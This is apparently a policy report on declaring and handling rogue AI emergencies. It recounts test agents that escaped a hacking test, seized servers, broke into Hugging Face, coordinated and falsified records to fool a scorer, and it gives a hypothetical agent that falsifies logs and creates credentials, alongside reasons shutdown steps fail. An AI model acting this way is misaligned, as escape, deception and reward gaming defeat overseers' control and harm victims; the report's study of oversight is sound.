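This section applies each rule to what people knew at the time, which is fairer than judging with hindsight whether someone should have raised the alarm. The ratings below are estimates, and on several dates only OpenAI's staff had the evidence.

| Date | New evidence | US severity level | Would SB 53 require a report? | Gomez criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
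| June 27 | OpenAI staff learn that agents in a hacking test are passing notes and probing the internal network | 0 or 1 | No | Discard or alert |
| July 5 | OpenAI staff learn that agents have taken over an internal server | 1 | Probably not | Alert |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unidentified AI agent | 2 | No developer is known | Alert, arguably escalate |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that the agents were its own and had escaped a test | 2, arguably 3 | Doubtful | Escalate, until OpenAI confirms control |
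| July 29 | OpenAI staff shut down the last known related model | 2 | Doubtful | Alert |
| August 26 | METR reports that agents coordinated and falsified records | 2, arguably 3 | Less doubtful, but still unclear | Alert |

On the US severity scale, level 3 is the lowest level that counts as a significant incident, and it requires a likely "demonstrable impact" on national interests. The agents did not cut off any essential service, and Hugging Face had stopped them by July 21, so level 2 is the easiest rating to defend. An official who wanted level 3 could point out that public confidence counts as a national interest at that level, and that the government treated the SolarWinds breach as significant although it was espionage.

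The numerical method gives a similar impression. With the invented weights used earlier for the electricity company, a plausible score on July 21 is 38 out of 100, compared with 75 for the company. The score consists of 8 points for the intruders' activity, 9 for its location, 5 for the actor, 5 for stolen information, 4 for recoverability, 4 for other industries' dependence on Hugging Face, 3 for potential impact and none for disrupted services.

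The case for level 3 was strongest on July 12, when the agents had administrator-level access and were still extending it. Many developers download models and software from Hugging Face, so an intruder with that access might have reached them too. The agents did change one private code repository, but the change never went into a release. OpenAI could have identified the agents, but on July 12 it didn't yet know about the break-in. By the time officials could have known what was happening and who was responsible, the danger had mostly passed and the rating should have been lower.

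**California's SB 53.** Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deceptive models could have applied. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined each element of that clause soon after OpenAI's announcement. They thought the agents might have deceived their developer, but the public facts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The hardest element to meet was the requirement that the deception demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

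Sources also disagree about the law's exception for tests. KQED wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because it covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox. Their reading fits the wording better. Under KQED's, a developer could avoid reporting almost any escape by its agents during a test.

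A deputy director of California's emergency office told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. METR's findings on falsified records, published 16 days later, make the deception element much easier to meet. However, the agents were mainly trying to fool the scoring program, and OpenAI would have to accept that this counted as subverting its monitoring. The findings don't settle whether the element about catastrophic risk was met. One lawyer could argue that 700 agents attacking a company together shows a greater risk of mass harm, and another that a break-in to cheat on a test falls far short of a risk of 50 deaths.

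Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether such conditions apply until someone has investigated, even though a report is meant to start that investigation. The dates support their objection, because even if the clause had clearly covered the July 5 discovery, SB 53's 15-day deadline would have been July 20, a week after the break-in ended.

**The Gomez criteria**, from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), come closest to a clear trigger. Under the loss-of-control test in the longer version of the framework, an incident escalates at once if the developer lacks "confirmed ability to intervene, correct, or shut down" the system or network of agents.

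The result depends on what counts as confirmed. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests within six hours of the alert on July 19, which suggests that it could intervene. But it didn't report until July 23 that all workloads of the model family were shut down, and it found and shut down one more version on July 29. On a strict reading, the incident should have escalated on July 20 and remained at the higher level for up to nine days. On a looser reading, stopping the tests was enough confirmation, and the incident deserved only an alert as a serious near miss.

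Gomez and colleagues favour caution in such cases. They distinguish containing a system, which people can often check within hours, from regaining control of it, which may take days or weeks to confirm. They tell assessors to start from the worst case consistent with the early evidence and revise it later. Assessors following that advice would probably have escalated on July 20 and lowered the rating at the end of the month. International coordination would also have been useful during that period, because the agents had used accounts on other companies' services and other developers were running similar tests.

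The criteria would have been less help on July 5, when OpenAI seemed to have regained control. An assessor would have concluded that it had, and three days later that conclusion turned out to be wrong.

On August 6, IST rated the OpenAI, Anthropic and British cases together at level 2 of 5 on its own scale. Its published indicators seem to imply a higher level, since three in a single case are supposed to point to level 4, and IST found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in the British case. The low rating is sensible because a maintainer stopped the attempt and IST knew of no resulting harm, but it means the analysts' overall judgement decided the level.

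### The trigger that would have helped

The break-in had already ended by July 16, so no declaration after that date could have prevented it. A declaration could have been useful on June 27 or July 5, but only OpenAI's staff knew anything then.

The June decision is easier to defend than it looks now. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone, and agents in a hacking test can be expected to probe networks. If such alerts were common and nearly always harmless, reporting each one to a government would have produced many false alarms. The notes between agents were a more unusual sign, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand their significance even in early July.

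July 5 was different because taking administrator control of a company's server is much stronger evidence than probing a network, and it had happened outside the limits of the test. Keeping the tests off for another week would also have done little harm if the alarm had proved false, mainly delaying research. Under the threshold rule, even a low probability of another escape would have justified waiting until someone understood how the agents had been coordinating. This required either an internal rule that took the decision to resume away from the people who wanted the test results or a duty to notify someone outside who could ask questions, but not an emergency declaration.

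Arnold and Llerena would allow longer reporting deadlines for events like the Hugging Face breach, so that companies can concentrate on fixing the problem. Where a full report would interfere with that work, they suggest a simple notice first. The longer deadline makes sense for a full report, but if an escape might recur, a two-line notice on the first day would be more useful than a thorough report two weeks later.

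OpenAI has since said it will define which behaviours require escalation inside the company, and who may pause or shut down the activity. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which had occurred by the end of May.

### The outages that were not an attack

Between November 11 and 17, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. After a summer of stories about escaped agents, many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press reported that month, in "Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes", that neither the government nor the companies had evidence that the failures were linked or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had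 not caused its outage.

That week would rank well above the Hugging Face break-in on a scale that measures disruption. Used to detect rogue AI, such a scale would have missed the escaped agents in July and raised a false alarm over ordinary faults in November.

On about November 14, officials lacked the specific evidence that credible suspicion of a rogue AI attack requires. They could have made a superficially good case for declaring an emergency, because several important organisations had failed within days, agents had recently shown that they could break into companies, and waiting might have let an attack spread. But large outages also happen without any attacker, and clusters occur by chance. Suppose officials had put the probability of a rogue AI attack in any given week at one in 1,000, and thought a cluster like this was 20 times as likely in a week with an attack as in a week without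 one. The cluster would have raised the probability of an attack to only about 2 percent.

A mistaken declaration could have made the outages worse. If officials had ordered companies to isolate their networks, engineers would have had more trouble restoring services. Officials might also have told everyone to install security fixes faster, which could have added to the problem because hurried fixes can cause failures. The Associated Press described an indirect connection with AI, with organisations hurrying to fix software flaws that AI had found. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such work.

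An announcement that blamed AI would have risked a cry-wolf effect. It would also have been hard to withdraw, because officials would also say there was "no evidence of an attack" in the early stages of a well-hidden one.

Aviation officials could still deal with a network fault without deciding whether AI was behind it, and investigators could compare logs from the affected organisations for signs of a common intruder. The first of the Gomez criteria works well here because assessors who have little confidence about AI's role keep the case open and look for better evidence before going further.

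### Did the system cope?

OpenAI took several strong measures without any public declaration. On July 25, it stopped all training and use of the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and locked away the model's weights. Fortune (2026) reported that in August, OpenAI said its next model, Astra, had reached a threshold for dangerous hacking ability, and paused some internal work until it had better security. Axios reported that on August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

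In the largest pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, according to its November 2026 account, "Managing frontier AI risk". The company now runs its most advanced training without live internet access and says it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These steps are much more drastic than any a Cyber Unified Coordination Group could have ordered.

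Someone sceptical of emergency powers could reasonably conclude that companies coped without them. Hugging Face detected the agents and stopped them before anyone in government had to act. OpenAI announced its responsibility a day after discovering it, and the announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Companies then paused work at their own expense. A declaration in July would have come too late to help Hugging Face, and might have discouraged the next company from being so open.

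Others argue that the public had to rely on the developers' judgement at every stage. OpenAI's staff decided in June that the test could continue, and in July that it could resume. The company also chose when to tell Australia and limited what the outside investigators could examine. METR's review covered June 26 to July 13 and left out the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR did get more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models, so the review was far from a whitewash. But it did not examine whether managers should have acted sooner.

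The first reading is persuasive about the week of July 16, when the response was fast, but it gives much less reason for confidence about the next escape. IST points out that Hugging Face was an unusual victim, an AI company that used AI to defend itself, and that an organisation with weaker defences could have suffered much more. The Australian agency didn't report its own breach for 83 days, presumably because it hadn't noticed. Part of the good outcome in July may also have been luck. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, in the middle of the attack, and METR doesn't know why.

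The known cases are also a biased sample. The public knows about them because a victim noticed or a developer went looking and then chose to publish. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* warns that incidents this severe can go unreported under existing laws. If other developers had similar break-ins and kept quiet, the record would look just as reassuring as it does now.

The pauses have the same weakness. They may well have been the right decisions, and OpenAI probably made them faster than a government could have. But outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's account to judge whether 11 days in September were enough. A competitor that judged the same evidence differently could have kept training.

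## Who could declare a rogue AI emergency today, and with what powers?

OpenAI could stop its own training in September because it still controlled the computers. If a company couldn't or wouldn't stop a system, a government would have to do it. None of the main AI powers appears to have a law written for that situation. Officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China could all declare some kind of emergency over a rogue AI, but what they could order is much less clear, especially if the AI were running on machines whose owner had done nothing wrong.

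### American agencies

CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, can order civilian federal agencies to disconnect or repair their systems. It can't give private companies such orders, but it can warn them, share technical details and send experts to a company that asks for help.

The FBI can do more to private computers, but it needs a judge's approval. Federal court rules let a judge issue a single warrant for remote access to machines in many districts, including machines whose location is hidden. In 2021 the FBI got court approval to delete hackers' tools from hundreds of American email servers without asking the owners. The FBI might be able to use the same method to remove an AI agent from machines that investigators had already identified.

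To get a warrant, the FBI would have to show probable cause that the machines held evidence or tools of a crime. The main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, so a company whose agent escaped by accident may not have committed that crime. A judge would probably approve a warrant anyway if the agent was breaking into hospitals. A warrant would be harder to get if the agent was earning money and paying for its own servers.

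The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models by agreement with their developers. It may be the agency best placed to judge whether a model could have escaped by itself, but it belongs to a standards institute that doesn't regulate anyone. CAISI also didn't exist when President Obama issued PPD-41, so it has no lead role in the government's response to cyber incidents.

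### Would emergency laws reach a private AI system?

The President could declare a national emergency within hours, but would then need to find a specific power to use. These are the likeliest candidates:

| Law | Who decides | Main condition | Why it might not stop a rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stafford Act | President | States need federal help to save lives or avert a catastrophe | It provides money and relief staff, but no power to shut down a company's computers |
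| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad | An American model on American servers might not qualify |
| Communications Act | President | For wired networks, a war or the threat of one | An accidental escape is neither |
| Federal Power Act | President, then the Energy Secretary | An attack on the grid, or imminent danger of one | Its purpose is to keep the grid working, so cutting off a customer would be a stretch |
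| Export controls | Commerce Department | Foreigners' access to controlled technology | They work only if a company still controls who has access |

The economic powers law could begin to apply once an AI had copied itself to other countries and was attacking from there, but by then the AI would be much harder to stop.

A President could also act first and defend the decision in court later. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and eight weeks later the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress. Eight weeks might be long enough to deal with an escaped AI. But a legally doubtful order works only if people obey it, and a data centre operator facing large losses might ask a judge to block it the same day.

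The government has already improvised once, using export controls on June 12, 2026 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. It was concerned about the model's hacking abilities. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that this in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. He calls the powers ad hoc and "potentially legally questionable", and objects that the company got no due process.

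The June order shows that officials can act quickly against a cooperative company. It gives little reason to think they could stop a rogue AI, because Anthropic still controlled the model and could cut off customers' access.

### What the White House accord leaves voluntary

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. In December, Reuters reported in "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

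All of these commitments are voluntary. A company that missed a deadline could suffer for breaking a promise to the President, but it would not be breaking the law. Companies outside the accord have made no such commitments. Outside auditors may well notice problems that a company's own staff would overlook, and good internal controls could prevent an escape. But a voluntary agreement can't give an official the legal power to shut down a system when its developer refuses, or when someone else owns the machines it runs on.

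### The federal bills

Members of Congress have proposed several such powers, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on advanced AI as of December 4: the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals with shutdowns.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How far the trigger defines the evidence |
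|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | A model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" | Secretary of Commerce | It defines the harm but sets no probability |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident, such as "a loss-of-control scenario" | Secretary of Homeland Security | It lists types of incident |
| SAFE AI Act | Models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", in a sponsor's words | Secretary of Commerce | The sponsor's phrase sets no standard |
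| MONITOR Act | A planned release, with "approval required" first | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A developer needs approval even without signs of an emergency |

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has the most detailed procedure. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would not need that official's agreement. Representative Lori Trahan, who led the original bill with Obernolte, has since released a revised version that he hasn't formally joined.

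The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and it defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with the same thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage. "Imminent" therefore describes the risk, and the disaster itself could be further off. On a literal reading, a model that might cause a disaster next year could present a catastrophic risk today. A company's lawyers would argue for a narrower reading, and it is hard to predict who would win because the bill doesn't state how probable the disaster must be.

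Longer orders require more evidence. A provisional order needs only a "preliminary determination" and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

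A company could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, a term that is not in the bill's definitions. If the company waited until the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30, the Secretary would have only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. During those weeks, a court could block the provisional order only over a constitutional claim.

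This design makes sense when a developer is running a dangerous model. The bill could have applied to OpenAI's tests in July because it covers internal use as well as public release, but officials might have struggled to show that agents trying to cheat on a test posed a material risk of 50 casualties.

It is much less suited to an escaped model. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A cloud company renting servers to an escaped copy isn't clearly in any of these groups, even after officials have told it that the customer is an escaped model. The order would also cover modified versions of the model, which would help if another company had adapted it, but someone would still need to be able to switch them off.

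The July bill would also bar all federal officials, including the President, from using any other means to restrict a developer on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another improvised order like the one in June. But if the Secretary of Commerce didn't believe the warnings, nobody else could issue an order on that ground. Bullock notes that the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns.

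The reporting duties may do more for early detection. Under the July text, any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised removal of its weights is a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt. SB 53 counts them only if they result in death or injury. The new Under Secretary would receive the reports, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). But like SB 53, the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it.

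The **AI Kill Switch Act**, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing (Tom's Hardware, *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*).

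After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a series of measures, starting with limits on how fast a model runs. The Secretary would consult the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include those that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, as well as sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability from monitoring, and loss of control.

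Those last three are pre-harm triggers, and they are closer to what officials could observe in the first days of an escape than a forecast of 50 casualties is. Officials still couldn't act before an incident, and developers would have 15 days to report one, as under SB 53. If Congress also passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, that act's exclusivity clause could block some orders under this bill unless Congress wrote a cross-reference into this bill.

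Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and, according to Targeted News Service, draft text on December 2. Jacobs used the phrase "serious and immediate danger" to describe the bill's "targeted emergency authority" in a press release from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), so the phrase is a summary and not a legal test. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

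Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three main bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The evaluators could give officials direct evidence during an incident like the server takeover at OpenAI in July. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could order a halt but would still rely heavily on developers for evidence.

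The MONITOR Act, a bill from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This could keep a dangerous model off the market, but it doesn't help much if the model escapes during development. A regulator might also approve a model that later got out of control, and would then need a separate way to stop copies the licence holder doesn't control.

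Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the draft.

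### California

California's governor can declare a state of emergency over conditions of "extreme peril" to people and property, and the statute's examples include cyberterrorism. During a state of emergency, the governor can commandeer private property if the state pays for it. As written, that power may apply to a Californian data centre more directly than any federal emergency law does. Nobody has tested it against an AI system, and the governor has no authority over servers in Virginia or Ireland.

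The state's Office of Emergency Services can receive reports of AI incidents but has no specific power to shut a model down. Recommendations issued in the state on November 18, 2026, include an emergency shutdown authority, but they are not law.

California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to build shutdown capabilities before training their models, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting. Under such a requirement, an official with the power to order a shutdown could at least expect the mechanism to exist.

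### Six ways to stop an AI system

A legal power is useful only if someone can carry out the order. In an October 2026 paper for Brown University, Colgan and colleagues concluded that American officials couldn't cut a rogue AI's power both quickly and lawfully. They set out six steps that people could take beforehand or when the power needs to be cut.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
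|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Its developer, or the company using it | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, doesn't answer or is compromised, and a court order takes time |
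| 5. Force companies to cut its network connections | Internet carriers, exchanges and data centres | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable |
| 6. Cut off grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Their example is a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials under the firm's billing account and collects payments disguised as consulting fees. The original developer can't shut it down because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version. The firm notices nothing because the agent falsifies its logs.

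This case is useful because the law matters most when the hardware is in a known place and its operator has a right to object. In a threat to civilisation, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. If the agent could move to other computers faster than anyone could find it and issue an order, cutting the power would probably fail whatever the law allowed. Even when the location is known, Colgan and colleagues think that the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts and that cutting grid power is a weak backstop. In two recent events, on-site generators kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

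Authorities would also have more places to search than people might expect, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A copy could therefore operate from smaller and less visible sites than the one where the model was trained.

The paper gives four reasons why officials might reach the last step. The developer might be unwilling to act, or unable to. The AI might have compromised the systems people would use to stop it. People might not agree quickly enough that they had lost control. A hostile AI would try to cause all four together, for instance by falsifying records and persuading the people in charge that nothing was wrong. That would make them more likely to coincide than if they were independent, in which case a 10 percent chance of each would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of all four.

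A formal declaration would help most with resolving disagreement, provided officials had agreed beforehand what evidence would justify one. They should accept evidence from outside the affected company, such as a cloud provider's traffic records, because the company's own records may be false. A declaration would do little about a copy of the AI that nobody could find.

### Extreme options

Some measures go beyond the six steps and would affect whole regions or the world. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Vermeer considered three of them for an AI that had already spread globally. Governments could explode nuclear weapons at high altitude to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computers. None looked dependable. The pulse and the internet shutdown would do enormous damage to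 people who depend on the same electronics and networks, and the specialised AI could itself get out of control.

No one could lawfully order most of this on the world's behalf. The internet has no central switch, so many governments and companies would have to act together to shut it down. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids its members, including the United States, Britain and Russia, from carrying out nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or outer space. These options are therefore more a reason to make the earlier steps work than a plan an official could adopt after declaring an emergency.

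### Britain

British ministers have a much broader general power. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, they can make emergency regulations, which are temporary laws, without separately declaring an emergency. The regulations must respond to an event that "threatens serious damage to human welfare", which includes events that may disrupt energy, communications or health services. Ministers can act before any harm occurs if the emergency is about to happen.

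The King makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if waiting would cause serious delay. Whoever makes them must be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing laws might be too slow or too weak. The regulations can ban specified activities and take property, with or without compensation, so they could probably require a data centre to shut down. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them within seven days, and they lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.

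No government has ever used these powers, even for COVID-19. Ministers would be facing an unfamiliar threat, and officials would have to draft the regulations quickly. An agent that had entered the systems of thirty small firms and damaged nothing would be a difficult case, because ministers would need a reason to think it threatened serious damage and that this wasn't just an ordinary intrusion.

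The Communications Act 2003, a separate law, may be a quicker way to cut connections. A minister can direct the telecoms regulator, Ofcom, to suspend a provider's network or service if there are "reasonable grounds for believing" that this is necessary for public safety or national security. That is a recognisable standard of evidence, but the power applies to communications providers, so it may not cover a cloud company that only rents out computing.

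On October 12, 2026, the British government announced that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute were working on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that such an incident could unfold faster and more widely than the incidents governments are designed to handle. Ministers will also consider how organisations should identify and report near misses, and whether to strengthen a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from loss of control of AI.

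These plans are useful, but the announcement created no new power and set no trigger. The government said it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry out the measures. AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Until then, Britain has a broad power to act but no public rule for when an AI incident would justify using it.

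### The European Union

In the European Union, the people who could coordinate the response to a crisis are different from those who could act against an AI developer, and national governments have most of the control over local machines.

The AI Office can investigate companies that supply general-purpose models. The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at European level. Where necessary, the Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests under the AI Act, but a developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

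When a panel of independent scientists has reason to suspect a "concrete identifiable risk", it can prompt an investigation by sending the AI Office an alert. That standard is low enough to be useful early. But like the American bills, the AI Act focuses on the company that supplies a model, and a recall can't retrieve copies that the company no longer controls. The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue over whether it covered an escape from an internal test like OpenAI's.

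EU-CyCLONe, a separate network of national cyber crisis authorities, handles large cyber crises, meaning incidents that exceed one country's capacity to respond or significantly affect at least two countries. Its members share information, coordinate their responses and advise political leaders, but the network can't order a company or a government to disconnect anything.

For a wider crisis, the country holding the presidency of the EU Council can activate the Union's political crisis arrangements, which bring governments and EU institutions together. This is the closest European equivalent to declaring an emergency, but it mainly improves coordination. Police and national regulators would still have to act against data centres under their own countries' laws. An incident affecting ten countries might require ten legal orders, each based on a different standard of evidence.

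### China

China's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, names AI security among the risks that officials should prepare for. It leaves detailed procedures to more specialised plans. Naming the risk makes it easier to assign responsibility beforehand, but doesn't settle which behaviour by an AI model would count as an emergency.

Chinese law usually ranks emergencies in four levels. Local governments handle the less serious ones, and the State Council, the national cabinet, leads the response to the most serious. A formal state of emergency is a further step. The Standing Committee of the national legislature can decide to impose one on the whole country or an entire province, and the State Council can do so for part of a province.

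China's emergency powers are clearer than those of the United States. The Cybersecurity Law lets the government restrict network communications in a particular area during a major public security incident, if the State Council orders or approves it. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, coordinates the response to serious cyber incidents. The state also has great influence over telecoms and power companies, so it could probably carry out a shutdown faster than most governments.

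Central officials could respond quickly only if someone told them about the problem. Companies and local officials may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure, as the slow confirmation of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan suggests. Strong shutdown powers also make false alarms more harmful, because officials could cut off a large area over weak evidence before anyone could object.

### Between governments

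No international body has a specific mandate to declare a rogue AI emergency. The United Nations Security Council could come closest. It can decide that an event threatens international peace and require member states to respond, including by interrupting communications. The event doesn't have to be a war. In September 2014, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat.

The Security Council has no published criteria for AI incidents, though, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Two of them, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading developers, and either might object to a finding that blamed one of its companies or let foreign inspectors examine a model's weights. Even if a resolution passed, governments would still have to find the machines running the AI and shut them down.

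Members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime keep 24-hour contact points and can ask one another to preserve computer data. The UN also has a directory of national contacts for serious cyber incidents. These channels could help officials trace an escaped agent across borders, but a contact point that can pass on a warning may not have the authority to declare an emergency.

Countries can also cut their own connections. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, lets a state suspend international communications services if it immediately notifies other states. This might slow an agent's spread into that country. It could also cut investigators off from evidence abroad, and other governments might suspect an attack if the notice were brief.

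If one government believed a rogue AI was behind an attack, its diplomats could call other governments, but the governments would have no agreed way to verify the claim or decide together whether the evidence was sufficient. Escalation criteria like those Gomez and colleagues designed could give them a starting point, if governments adopted such criteria before an incident.

The gaps differ from place to place:

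| Place | Who could declare or activate a response | Who could order a shutdown | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Judges in particular cases, and agencies for limited purposes | No clear power over private machines without a foreign threat, a war or a crime |
| California | Governor | Governor, within the state | Existing powers are untested on AI, and the shutdown authority is only a recommendation |
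| Britain | Ministers, by making regulations | Ministers, with Ofcom for networks | No public trigger for AI, and plans for AI agents are unfinished |
| European Union | Council presidency, for political coordination | The Commission for developers' models, and national authorities for local machines | No single body can do both |
| China | State Council or the legislature's Standing Committee | State Council and the authorities under it | The national plan doesn't define which AI events qualify |
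| International | UN Security Council, subject to vetoes | National governments | No agreed criteria and no body assigned to check the evidence |

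## Who should hold the trigger, and what should limit its use?

To fill these gaps, a legislature would have to choose who declares the emergency. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want AI kill switches without making clear who would use them, what they would shut off, or when that would be justified. There are five plausible candidates to declare the emergency, and each has weaknesses.

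| Candidate | Access to evidence | Speed | Technical skill | Conflicts of interest | Legitimacy | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best, for its own models | Minutes | High | Severe | Low | Its own servers and accounts |
| Cyber agency | Good on victims, poor on models | Hours to days | High on break-ins, lower on AI | Few | Moderate | Contacts with foreign agencies |
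| AI institute | Good if developers cooperate | Hours to days | High on models | Relies on developers for access | Moderate | A network of similar institutes |
| Head of government | Second-hand | Hours, once convinced | Low | Political | High at home | Diplomacy |
| International body | Whatever states and companies share | Days to weeks | Mostly borrowed | Rivalry between members | High if rivals join | Wide, but with little power to enforce |

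The developer usually sees the evidence first and can stop its own model faster than anyone else. R Street, a free-market think tank, criticised the government order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, arguing that every model has vulnerabilities that need patching and that this is not a national security crisis. That is a fair reason to leave most decisions to developers while they still control the product. It is much weaker once a model is running on other people's computers, because the company then has to judge whether its own mistake has become an emergency. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding agents in control of an internal server, which can be a poor decision even when everyone acts in good faith. Developers should have a duty to stop their own systems and notify someone, but they shouldn't have the final say on whether there is an emergency.

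Representatives Lieu and Moran would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes the federal cyber agency, CISA. Some evidence for this choice comes from WannaCry, an attack in May 2017 that locked up more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), credits Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre with coordinating the response. But some hospital organisations shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't come early enough, and an independent researcher stopped the spread by buying a web domain. A cyber agency can evidently coordinate a response to software that spreads, but it knows less about AI models and would probably start by looking for a human attacker.

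Wilkinson and colleagues would give formal crisis mandates to the government institutes that test AI models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants an independent American agency built around CAISI, with the power to issue temporary orders. CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with five major developers. However, it has only about 30 staff, and the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, and would have Congress fund the agency so that it doesn't depend on industry fees.

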